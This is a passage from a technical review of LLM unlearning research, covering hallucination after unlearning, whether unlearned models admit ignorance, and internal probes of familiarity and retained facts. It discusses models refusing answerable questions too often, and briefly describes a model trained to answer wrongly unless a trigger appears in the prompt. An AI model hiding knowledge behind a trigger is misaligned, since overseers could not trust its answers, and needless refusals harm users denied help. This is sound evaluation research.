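NPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of answers free of hallucination by 4.6 points and its forget-set accuracy by 57.2 points. The ratio of the first drop to the second is 0.08. A negative ratio means that measured hallucination decreased.

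| Method | Llama, free of hallucination | Llama, ratio | Mistral, free of hallucination | Mistral, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | | 81.9% | |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7% | 0.11 | 77.2% | 0.09 |
| NPO | 66.2% | 0.08 | 79.5% | 0.07 |
| Refusals, ordinary training | 85.1% | −0.35 | 76.4% | 0.11 |
| Refusals, DPO | 91.8% | −0.44 | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| False passages, ordinary training | 38.2% | 1.09 | 70.6% | 0.77 |
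| False passages, DPO | 44.9% | 0.47 | 33.5% | 0.97 |
| False answers, AltPO (similar to DPO) | 45.4% | 0.40 | 56.6% | 0.49 |

Two of the ratios that Ye and colleagues report for Llama don't match the paper's own figures. They report 1.235 for ordinary training on false passages and 0.499 for false passages with DPO, but dividing the figures gives 1.09 and 0.47. The methods rank in the same order with either set of ratios.

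Counterfactual training has the highest ratios on both models, and most of the drops in the underlying scores are large. But the ratio can exaggerate differences between methods, because it also rises when a method forgets little. Ordinary training on false passages lowered Mistral's HaluEval score by 11.3 points and DPO with refusals lowered it by 10.4, yet their ratios are 0.77 and 0.43, mainly because the training on false passages removed less of the forget set.

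Ye and colleagues suspect that the refusal methods improved Llama's HaluEval score because the resulting models refused too often, and refusals happened to score well on that benchmark. Both methods worsened Mistral's score, so the apparent benefit isn't general.

The results are good evidence that training on false facts damages something beyond the forget set, but weaker evidence that the model now invents facts elsewhere. Ye and colleagues define the spread of hallucination as an increase in answers that differ from the truth on unrelated questions. They intend this to capture fabrication, but gibberish and simple forgetting would also meet the definition. They also don't explain how they turned HaluEval's labeled answers into a score for the unlearned model. If the model had to judge whether each ChatGPT answer was sound, the score measures how well it recognizes hallucinations, and a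 new bias toward "yes" or "no" could change the score a lot in either direction.

### Models that answer questions about images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers similar failures in models that take images as well as text. The researchers made models forget unsafe answers about images, then wrote 800 harmless requests on subjects such as cooking and exam revision, using phrasing from those answers, such as numbered steps or "fill A with B". These requests resemble the forget set in form but not in subject, so they don't test knowledge of related facts.

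GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 and counted refusals.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, refused | LLaVA-1.5-7B, quality | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, refused | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.25% | 7.17 | 3.46% | 7.19 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training and penalty | 0.83% | 2.85 | 3.67% | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 1.00 | 0.58% | 1.02 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 32.50% | 3.96 | 30.54% | 2.67 |
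| RMU | 2.92% | 1.47 | 6.87% | 1.19 |

The NPO results are weak evidence about related knowledge, because both NPO models also scored zero on three standard tests and had evidently collapsed. The RMU results are more informative. On LLaVA, RMU left two of the three standard scores almost unchanged but lowered the quality score for answers to the harmless requests to 1.47. The model refused only 2.92% of those requests, so it nearly always tried to answer but did so poorly.

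You et al. don't report how often the models answered wrongly, but the figures for "I don't know" tuning allow a rough estimate. Even if every refusal on LLaVA got the lowest grade of 1, the remaining answers would average only 5.4, compared with 7.17 for the original model. On Qwen they would average 3.4. Refusals therefore explain only part of the loss, and many of the attempted answers must have been poor too. However, GPT-4o was told to identify refusals by phrases such as "I can't", so it may have missed some replies in which the model only said it didn't know. The grade also combines fluency, relevance and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the poor answers were false or incoherent.

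As a remedy, You and colleagues propose filtering out activation patterns common to many texts before applying the unlearning loss. On LLaVA, this removed the unsafe answers and kept quality at 7.07. On Qwen, quality stayed at 7.16, but the model complied with 80% of unsafe requests, up from 17% before unlearning.

### Nobody has measured confidence in these errors

No published study appears to record how confident an unlearned model is in its wrong answers about related people. RWKU's questions on related facts could be used to measure this. But as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) explains, RWKU scores these answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output in the same order. If the correct answer is "Rantzau", then "Berlin" and "here here here" both score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a fluent wrong answer from gibberish. It also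 doesn't use the model's probabilities.

Several studies partly address this question. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) had other language models sort answers into factual, plausible but wrong, and fabricated or incoherent, but only for questions about the subjects the models were meant to forget, Harry Potter and US senators. The last category also combines invented answers with gibberish. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) records confidence in related facts, but uses it to test whether those facts still support the removed one.

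Sun and colleagues come closest. They turn each candidate answer into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Berlin, and measure the entropy over "yes" and "no". A low-entropy "yes" to a wrong answer would be a confident error. They asked about the removed facts, but the same procedure would work for related ones.

Existing results show that unlearned models often give wrong answers about facts related to the forget set instead of refusing. They don't show that the models are overconfident, because a single fluent answer reveals little about the probability the model assigns to it. A model that wrongly names Vienna as someone's birthplace in 9 of 30 attempts, and various other cities in the rest, is unsure, even if each answer sounds confident. It would be confidently wrong only if it named Vienna nearly every time.

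Repeated sampling of this kind on RWKU questions that the original model answered correctly would show how often unlearning turns a known fact into a confident error. A person or a judge model would still have to sort the answers that agree across samples, since a model that breaks down can also repeat the same gibberish.

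## Can the model say which questions it can no longer answer?

Wrong answers from an unlearned model would matter much less if the model declined the questions it can no longer answer. Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models do this, mainly on Zephyr-7B after it had unlearned the hazardous biology in WMDP-Bio. After most unlearning methods, the model almost never responded that it did not know. Extra training can make it refuse most questions about the removed subject, but Gu and colleagues did not check whether it also refuses related questions that it can still answer.

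### How the measures work

Suppose a test question asks what type of genome the smallpox virus has. The answer is double-stranded DNA. (This example is invented and more harmless than the real questions.)

Gu and colleagues asked each model about 1,200 WMDP-Bio questions without giving answer options. The *refusal rate* is the share of replies that express uncertainty or decline to answer, such as "I don't know." They ran the test with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure, and the main figures appear to average the two sets of results.

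A refusal might not last, so each one was followed by "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", to be answered yes or no. A refusal persists if the model says yes or refuses again. The initial refusal rate times the share of refusals that persist gives the refusal rate after two rounds.

In the multiple-choice version, options A to D are four types of genome and option E is "I don't know". A model might choose E just because it comes last, rather than to admit ignorance. As a control, Gu and colleagues replaced the text of option E with "I like the weather in California". A model that responds to the meaning of "I don't know" should choose E much less often in the control. They also ran a version that puts the non-genome option in a random position.

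### Refusals on open questions

The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, with the last column calculated from the other two. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to protect retained abilities better, and ReVa is Gu and colleagues' method, described below.

| Model | Refused | Refused after two rounds | Share of refusals that persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
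| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| Entropy maximization with retain training | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU removed much of the tested knowledge, but refusals did not rise. The rates of 1.85% and 1.36% correspond to about 22 and 16 refusals, too few to show a change in either direction. Many of these may also be false alarms, because the detector finds refusals by matching phrases. When Gu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini's judgments on 4,000 replies, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not refusals. The persistence figures of 83% and 14% mean little because they come from the same few cases.

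The original model rarely refused either, although it got 35% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Counting refusals cannot detect self-knowledge in a chat model that almost never refuses. The RMU result therefore shows that users get no warning, but not whether the model could be trained to give one.

"I don't know" tuning after RMU raised refusals to 63.41%, but one follow-up question reduced them to 26.17%. Without RMU, the tuning had even less effect, raising refusals on Llama-3-8B (which the text of one appendix calls Qwen3-8B) from 5.92% to 15.01%. Only 35% of the tuned model's refusals persisted after the follow-up question, compared with 94% of the original model's. The tuned model then refused 5.3% of the questions and the original 5.6%, so the follow-up question eliminated the whole increase.

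### Retained knowledge

Refusing questions from the forget set is of little use if the model has also lost knowledge or abilities it should keep. RMU did no damage on the world-knowledge test, and with ReVa added, the model answered 1,592 questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original Zephyr. "I don't know" tuning lowered the count to 1,512 when it followed RMU and to 1,502 when used alone. Used alone, it also cut the model's instruction-following score from 99.0% to 26.6%.

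NPO left only 53 correct answers, as did three other methods from the gradient-ascent family. Four separately trained models are unlikely to keep the same amount of knowledge, so the 53 are probably questions where the scoring counts unusable output as correct. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, did less damage and left 1,332 correct answers.

Gu and colleagues also report that ReVa improves honesty on retained knowledge, based on two other measures. The first is how often the model answers yes when asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable, and this rose from 87.88% to 91.00%. The second is how well the model's accuracy holds up when it is given worked examples in which the right answer is always option A. That score rose from 53.37% to 71.37%.

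Neither measure tests whether the model can tell which retained questions it can answer. Self-agreement in particular depends little on knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, unlearning with gradient difference cut the number of correct answers from 1,720 to 505, but the model still approved 83.6% of its own answers, compared with 86.2% for the original model.

### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

With the special option always in last place, models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods often appeared to admit ignorance, but the option's meaning made no difference to the NPO model on Llama-3-8B. It chose the option for 71.01% of the questions when it read "I don't know" and for 71.12% when it was the sentence about the weather.

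The published averages show how mechanical this behavior was. Gu and colleagues repeated the test in several prompt formats, such as lowercase letters or Greek names for the options, and they list seven. One model, trained with a version of NPO meant to be harder to reverse, chose "I don't know" 57.14% of the time, which is 4/7. Its standard deviation across formats was 49.49 percentage points. For an average of 4/7, the largest possible standard deviation is

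$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.4949,$$

and a model can reach it only if its rate in every format is either 0% or 100%. This model must therefore have chosen the last option for every question in four of the formats and for none in the other three.

Putting the special option in a random position removes this artifact. The next table gives the results for Zephyr. Choosing answers without regard to their content would select the special option 20% of the time.

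| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| Gradient difference | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| "I don't know" tuning | 22.36% | 19.61% |

The original model chose "I don't know" almost three times as often as the irrelevant sentence, so it responded to the meaning. For the unlearned models, the two rates differ by only one to three percentage points. If each rate comes from all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, a three-point gap is about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence that these models responded to the meaning. A model that had lost these facts and recognized the loss would choose "I don't know" far more than 20% of the time.

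A rate near 20% doesn't prove that a model guesses at random, because a model that always answers "E" would also choose a randomly placed option a fifth of the time. General collapse can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO show it too and kept most of their other abilities.

The result for "I don't know" tuning is odd because that method leaves most of the knowledge in place. The model should usually have recognized the right answer, yet it chose a remark about the weather for almost a fifth of the questions. The model's damaged ability to follow instructions may explain this. On Llama-3-8B, the tuned model still followed instructions perfectly. With the special option listed last, it chose "I don't know" 9.77% of the time and the weather remark 1.86%.

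Even a model that responds to meaning may not have good self-knowledge. The original Llama-3-8B chose "I don't know" for 12.14% of the questions on average, with a standard deviation of 23.67 points across seven formats. This is possible only if the rate in at least one format was 58% or higher. That format is most likely the one that tells the model to choose "I don't know" if it is not confident. If so, at least half of the model's "I don't know" answers in that format were to questions it would otherwise have got right, partly by luck, because it got only 29% of the questions wrong when it didn't have that option. The one-sentence instruction apparently made a model that rarely chooses "I don't know" choose it far too often.

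### ReVa

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) takes a model already unlearned with RMU or BLUR and pushes its activations on forget-set text towards a vector associated with refusal rather than a random vector.

To find that vector, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer from training data. One asks how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. A long system prompt told the model to admit when it didn't know. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, and averaged them over the 20 questions to get one vector $r$ for each layer. Training then minimizes

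$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t(x) - c\,r \rVert^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a forget-set text of $T$ tokens, $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the chosen layer, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. A second term, with a large weight, keeps activations on ordinary Wikipedia text where they were. Training took about 6 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 211 minutes for "I don't know" tuning.

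ReVa's refusals last longer than those from "I don't know" tuning, but they also become less frequent as the question is repeated. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues asked up to five times, rephrasing the question naturally each time. The refusal rate fell from 63.98% to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49%, a drop of about a fifth in every round. They don't report what the model said once it stopped refusing. If the facts are gone, those replies are guesses, and a persistent user gets the same unfounded answers that RMU alone would have given at once.

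ReVa's admissions of ignorance also do not carry over to multiple-choice questions. The model chose "I don't know" 7.18% of the time in the main results, but the comparison of layers gives 3.18% for what seems to be the same model, since its other scores match. The control rate for the irrelevant sentence is 3.50%, so the model chose "I don't know" either twice as often as the irrelevant sentence or slightly less often, depending on which figure is used. Both figures are far below its 60.86% refusal rate on open questions, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was only 30.56%, not far above guessing. When shown its earlier choice and asked to reconsider, it kept that choice 36% of the time, compared with 87% for the original model. Gu and colleagues list no results for ReVa with the special option in a random position.

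A model with usable knowledge of its own gaps should admit them in either format. The difference between formats suggests that ReVa teaches a way of replying to open questions. Its objective also trains this, because the loss moves the activations for all hazardous-biology text towards refusal, whether or not the model still knows the particular fact. Refusing 61% of the questions may therefore show only that the model recognizes the subject.

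Gu and colleagues argue that RMU has to come first, because refusal training on a model that still has the knowledge would be superficial. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because training the original model with ReVa barely changed it and produced too few refusals to judge. The model refused between 1.69% and 2.67% of the questions, depending on the layer, and its accuracy stayed between 64% and 65%.

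### What counts as admitting ignorance

Refusals on WMDP-Bio are hard to interpret because chat models may decline questions about dangerous biology for safety reasons. The detector accepts phrases such as "unable to answer" and the word "sorry", which fit both a safety refusal and an admission of ignorance. The training data for "I don't know" tuning also mixed the two. Its ten replies included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which a model could say whether or not it has that information.

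This may have made the tuned models look less consistent than they were. Suppose a model declines to discuss smallpox for safety reasons. If it is then asked whether it is sure it doesn't know the answer, it could truthfully answer no, and the test would count that as abandoning its refusal. Many of the tuned Llama model's abandoned refusals could be of this kind, since it had kept nearly all of the tested knowledge.

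The scoring can also overstate persistence. It treats "I'm sure" as a yes, so the reply "I'm sure it is double-stranded DNA" would count as a persistent refusal. A bias towards "yes" would also raise measured persistence, whether or not the model can answer the question. Repeating the question as the follow-up, as in the five-round test, avoids both problems.

### Refusing the right questions

The largest gap in the study is that it has no refusal rate for related questions the model can still answer, such as harmless questions about viruses. Without that rate, we can't tell whether ReVa taught the model to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. The 1,592 correct answers on world knowledge show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but those questions are far from the forget set. Gu and colleagues could also use their existing data to check whether the model refuses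 WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong in multiple-choice form more often than those it still answers correctly.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) includes the missing measurement for a different method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions. When tested on 400 questions about subjects close to the removed ones, each in ten wordings, the model refused 3.4% of the time and gave garbled repetitions of refusal words another 0.8% of the time. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. These figures are encouraging, but the 400 questions came from the retain set used in training. The model might refuse more often on related questions it was not trained on.

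Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, found that training on such borderline questions makes a large difference. They first tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about a person from RWKU. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward refusals on those questions and normal answers on *boundary questions*, which have the same form but name someone else, such as J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King. The resulting model scored 73.7 on RWKU's related facts, compared with 87.6 for the original model. When they replaced the boundary questions with questions about another removed person, the score fell to 23.6.

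They introduced this second stage because a model tuned only to refuse often turns down similar questions that it should answer. Their figures don't show that the second stage fixed this. The model scored higher on related facts after refusal tuning alone (77.4) than after the full procedure, although the full procedure removed much more of the target knowledge. RWKU's score measures word overlap, so it can't show how often either model refused.

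### Evidence from other experiments

No other group appears to have repeated Gu and colleagues' experiment. The closest thing to an independent check is an earlier paper, *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, like ReVa, trains a model so that forget-set questions produce the activations associated with being unable to answer. *LUNAR* tested this on PISTOL, a collection of invented contracts between companies, and measured how close each reply was in meaning to a set of model refusals.

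On Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent scored 0.353, NPO 0.352 and LUNAR 0.677. Results on two other 7-billion-parameter models were similar. When asked for the effective date of one contract, the NPO model gave a false date, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. These results support, on different data, two of Gu and colleagues' findings: that methods that only suppress an answer do not lead the model to admit ignorance, and that steering its activations towards refusal does.

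The retrained model scored 0.355, about the same as gradient ascent and NPO, and it also gave a made-up date. So if unlearning is judged by how well it matches a retrained model, not stating an inability to answer doesn't count as a failure. Shen and colleagues write that a retrained model states its inability to answer, but theirs did not.

LUNAR has the same ambiguity between ignorance and safety as the WMDP-Bio tests. In some experiments, Shen and colleagues took the target activations from harmful prompts, which trigger safety refusals. In others they used questions about imaginary things, where a refusal is closer to real ignorance. Both kinds of target worked about equally well for removing common facts, which suggests that the method needs activations that produce refusals, whatever the reason for the refusal.

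### "Honest ignorance" in models that take images

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, test refusal and remaining knowledge on the same questions. They worked with models that take images as well as text and used MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 invented people, each with a photograph and a biography. They call their goal *honest ignorance* and set three conditions for it:

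- When forced to choose among options, the model should rank the removed answer neither consistently first nor consistently last, since a consistent last place would also give the answer away.
- It should decline questions about removed people and answer those about everyone else.
- Its other abilities should survive.

Their method trains forgetting and refusing separately. To train forgetting, it applies the NPO loss only to the words that contain the answer, such as a name. To train refusing, a frozen copy of the model is told that it has no information about the person, and the model in training learns to imitate the copy's replies. The copy might still complete a half-written name, so the method first sets the probability of the removed words to zero. On retained questions, the copy is given the right answer instead, so the model learns to keep answering.

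*ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scale from 0 to 5 on which a fitting refusal gets 5, a wrong guess 1 or 2, and the right answer 0. GPT-4o mini used this scale to grade 50 replies about removed people. The new method averaged 5.00, 4.42 and 5.00 on three models. *ASRU* had reported 2.06 to 2.98 for its own method, which steers activations towards refusal and then uses reinforcement learning much as RULE does. NPO averaged between 0.14 and 0.18.

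The low NPO scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves after forgetting. They average 0.14 over 50 replies, so at most seven replies can have scored 1 or more. In at least 43, therefore, the judge found that the NPO model had revealed the right answer. The comparison shows that NPO failed to unlearn in this setup.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 multiple-choice questions about removed people. A reply counts as a refusal only if it is exactly "I don't know." In the forced test, the model had to name one of the four options.

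| Model | Refused | Right when forced | Refused, and wrong when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Original, told to reply "I don't know" | 100% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Original, with activations steered to refusal | 92.5% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| Unlearned by Chen and colleagues | 70.0% | 15.8% | 58.3% |

Chen and colleagues use the last column as a measure of honest refusal, because it counts only refusals backed by a wrong answer in the forced test. Their model barely differs on this measure from the original with an added instruction, since the gap between 58.3% and 56.7% is two questions out of 120. The forced test itself is much more informative, because it shows that the original model still had much of the knowledge it declined to give and that the unlearned model had lost its preference for the right answer. The unlearned model scored 15.8%, below the 25% expected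 from guessing, but it averaged 27.7% when Chen and colleagues rotated the order of the options.

The unlearned model refused 84 of the same 120 questions. When forced to answer, it got 14 of those 84 right and 70 wrong, and it got 19 of the 120 right overall. It therefore refused 74% of the questions it could answer and 69% of those it could not. Its refusals did not distinguish between the two groups, though they could have done little to distinguish them if the 19 right answers were lucky guesses. The steered model is a better test because it still had real knowledge. It refused 91% of the questions it got right when forced and 94% of those it got wrong.

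The refusals also seem to depend on recognizing the photograph. MLLMU-Bench has a second set of questions about the removed people, with reworded text and altered images. The unlearned 8-billion-parameter model answered 40% of the multiple-choice questions in this set correctly, compared with 5% of the standard ones. In open answers, its word overlap with the truth was 0.329, close to the original model's 0.354 and far above its own 0.080 on the standard questions. It must have answered many of these questions, because a model that mostly refused would have scored near zero. The rewording is probably not the cause, because accuracy was only 3.9% when Chen and colleagues reworded the standard questions and left the images alone.

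Unlike Gu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured refusals on related questions. Their model wrongly refused only 1.16% of the questions about retained people, but without the training on retained questions it refused all of them. It can evidently distinguish the removed people from the others. But its accuracy on the retained questions was 62.3%, so it answered more than a third of them wrongly instead of refusing. The second condition for honest ignorance rewards this behavior, because it counts every refusal about a retained person as a mistake, even when the model can't answer the question correctly. The model seems to have learned which people to refuse questions about, more than which questions it can answer. To distinguish these two possibilities, an experiment would have to count refusals separately for the retained questions that the model gets right and those that it gets wrong.

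## Probes of what the model registers internally

A refusal is weak evidence of what a model knows, because a model can decline questions it is able to answer. Researchers therefore also train probes on the model's internal activations. For a question about where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, a probe could read

- the fact itself: whether the activations favor Rantzau over Berlin or Vienna;
- familiarity: whether "Wilhelm Wattenbach" registers as a name the model has information about;
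- ability to answer: whether the model's reply will be right;
- forget-set membership: whether the question belongs to the data that the developer removed.

Only familiarity and ability to answer concern self-knowledge, because a model can store a fact without any internal sign that it does, and a membership probe separates two groups of texts that a researcher chose. The P(IK) output that Kadavath and colleagues trained measures ability to answer. The studies of unlearned models below measure stored facts, membership and familiarity.

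### Features for known and unknown names

The usual way of reading familiarity comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Single activations are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* re-expresses them as a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, of which only a few are active at any one token. If $x$ is the vector of activations at a token, then

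$$a(x) = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of features and $\sigma$ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ and penalizes the number of active features. Each feature has its own row in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of that row to the activations turns the feature up, a technique known as *steering*.

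Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and had the model complete statements about them, such as a player's birthplace. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature $j$ they then computed $f_j$, the share of names in each group that activated it at the name's last token. The *separation score* is the difference,

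$$s_j^{\mathrm{known}} = f_j^{\mathrm{known}} - f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}}.$$

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For unknown-name features, the known percentage is subtracted from the unknown one instead. To avoid features that respond only to, say, basketball players, Ferrando and colleagues chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

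These features only partly indicate whether a model recognizes a name. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of titles in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B. The known-name feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. An inactive unknown-name feature therefore doesn't prove that a model recognizes a name.

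Steering gives evidence that the features affect behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model about unknown names and turned up the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly every question. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no information about, but with steering it replied that it couldn't find information about a player of that name. The steering was strong, about twice the normal size of the activations, so this result shows only that the feature can produce refusals. A second experiment is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no part of the model could write in the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

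The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Turning it up reduced later layers' attention to the name. The model normally uses this attention to extract facts about the name. But the features had only a small effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown player or song, the model was still more likely to answer "yes" than "no".

This experiment cannot separate familiarity from the ability to answer, because its labels define a known name as one the model can answer questions about. Unlearning can separate the two by removing the facts about a name while leaving the name as familiar as before.

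### Familiarity is not ability to answer

Later work has mostly confirmed that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, but findings differ on how this produces refusals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it can cause hallucinations when it misfires. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, refusal is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and known-name features suppress it. In Gemma, turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and when Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, it didn't reduce them at all. The unknown-name feature had the expected effect in both Gemma and Llama.

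Recognizing a name also seems to be a separate process from retrieving facts about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study of this separation. In the Gemma follow-up, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, yet steering the name-recognition features still worked.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. The test used 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. A judge model graded five answers per famous athlete, and an athlete counted as correct only if all five passed. The judge was lenient about omissions and truncated answers, but not about invented achievements.

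| Model size | AUROC of familiarity probe | Athletes correct, strict judge | Athletes correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, although the model could give little correct information about the famous ones. The probes were much worse at predicting which famous athletes a model would get right. Where each group had at least eight athletes, their AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no clear pattern. Despite this familiarity signal, the models almost never refused or hedged. Of 2,520 answers, including those about obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged.

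Probes that predict a model's failures may be measuring question difficulty rather than self-knowledge. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe of the model's activations predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while averaging the failures of five other models on the same question achieved 0.86 to 0.93. The paper concludes that the probe mostly measures how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared two separately trained models.

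Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts errors in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, with an AUROC of 0.73. It is most active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They selected it by comparing right and wrong answers, which they didn't do for the familiarity features, so it is closer to a probe of whether the model can answer. They didn't test whether it reflects gaps in the model's own knowledge or how difficult the questions are in general.

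### Familiarity after gradient ascent

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) applied these measurements to unlearning. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 20 famous people from RWKU, one at a time. To find the features, they compared names from sources such as Wikipedia with the names of TOFU's fictional authors. In each layer, they took the five best features for known names and the five best for unknown names.

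They ran gradient ascent in three versions: on passages about the person, on the person's full name, and on the last token of the name. They stopped training when the model answered none of the questions about the person correctly, or after 200 passes. Known-name features were then active less often on the removed names than they had been in the original model, but unknown-name features were not active more often. So the names had become somewhat less familiar to the model without coming to resemble names it had never seen.

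Yamashita and colleagues also estimated how much information about the person was still present. They took the activations at the last token of the name, converted them directly into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and looked at the 50 most probable. The *attribute rate* is the share of those 50 that occur in RWKU's passages about the person, ignoring common words. All three versions of gradient ascent left the attribute rate almost unchanged, even though the model no longer gave the right answers.

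The attribute rate only crudely measures whether the model retains a particular fact. For Stephen King, the 50 tokens might include "horror" and "novel", which would show that the model still associates those words with his name, but not that it could recover his birthplace.

During training with NPO and RMU, scores on removed and retained facts tended to fall together for the three people tracked in the appendix, as they did with gradient ascent. Yamashita and colleagues also plot the attribute rate and the name features for both methods, but don't describe those results. They do conclude that "suppression-based" methods, which include NPO but not RMU, leave the internal representation largely intact.

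### Does the fact itself survive?

A different probe suggests that RMU and NPO can do more than hide an answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the activations at the last token of each option. The probe uses questions the model can answer to find a direction, which is the average difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognizes.

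On hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP, RMU lowered the rate of correct recognition in Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, compared with 0.35 for questions the original model couldn't answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, recognition on biology fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO. In Zephyr-7B, it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO. When Dingeto only hid the knowledge, for example by training a model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, recognition stayed at 0.85.

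This result is compatible with the unchanged attribute rate, because Yamashita and colleagues tested gradient ascent on famous people and measured associations with a name. The result may overstate how much RMU erases, since pushing all hazardous text towards one vector could make the four options hard for the probe to distinguish even if the weights still store the answer. Dingeto accepts that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge.

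One of Dingeto's runs targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, but recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. Dingeto describes the erasure as specific to its subject because those rates remain well above chance, but drops of 23 and 25 percentage points are large for subjects the run did not target. A test of self-knowledge could measure whether the model's confidence on those subjects also fell.

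### Moving a name from known to unknown

Yamashita and colleagues' own method trains the model to treat the removed name as unfamiliar. For each layer, it minimizes

$$L = \sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(-z_j + c,\, 0),$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the layer's known-name and unknown-name features, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ before the threshold, and $c$ is a margin, set to 1. Suppose a known-name feature has a value of 2.5 and an unknown-name feature a value of −0.5. They contribute 3.5 and 1.5 to the loss. The loss reaches zero when the first has fallen to −1 and the second has risen to 1, and training then has nothing left to push.

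The table gives results for 100 people on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For gradient ascent, NPO and RMU it shows whichever of the three versions forgot most.

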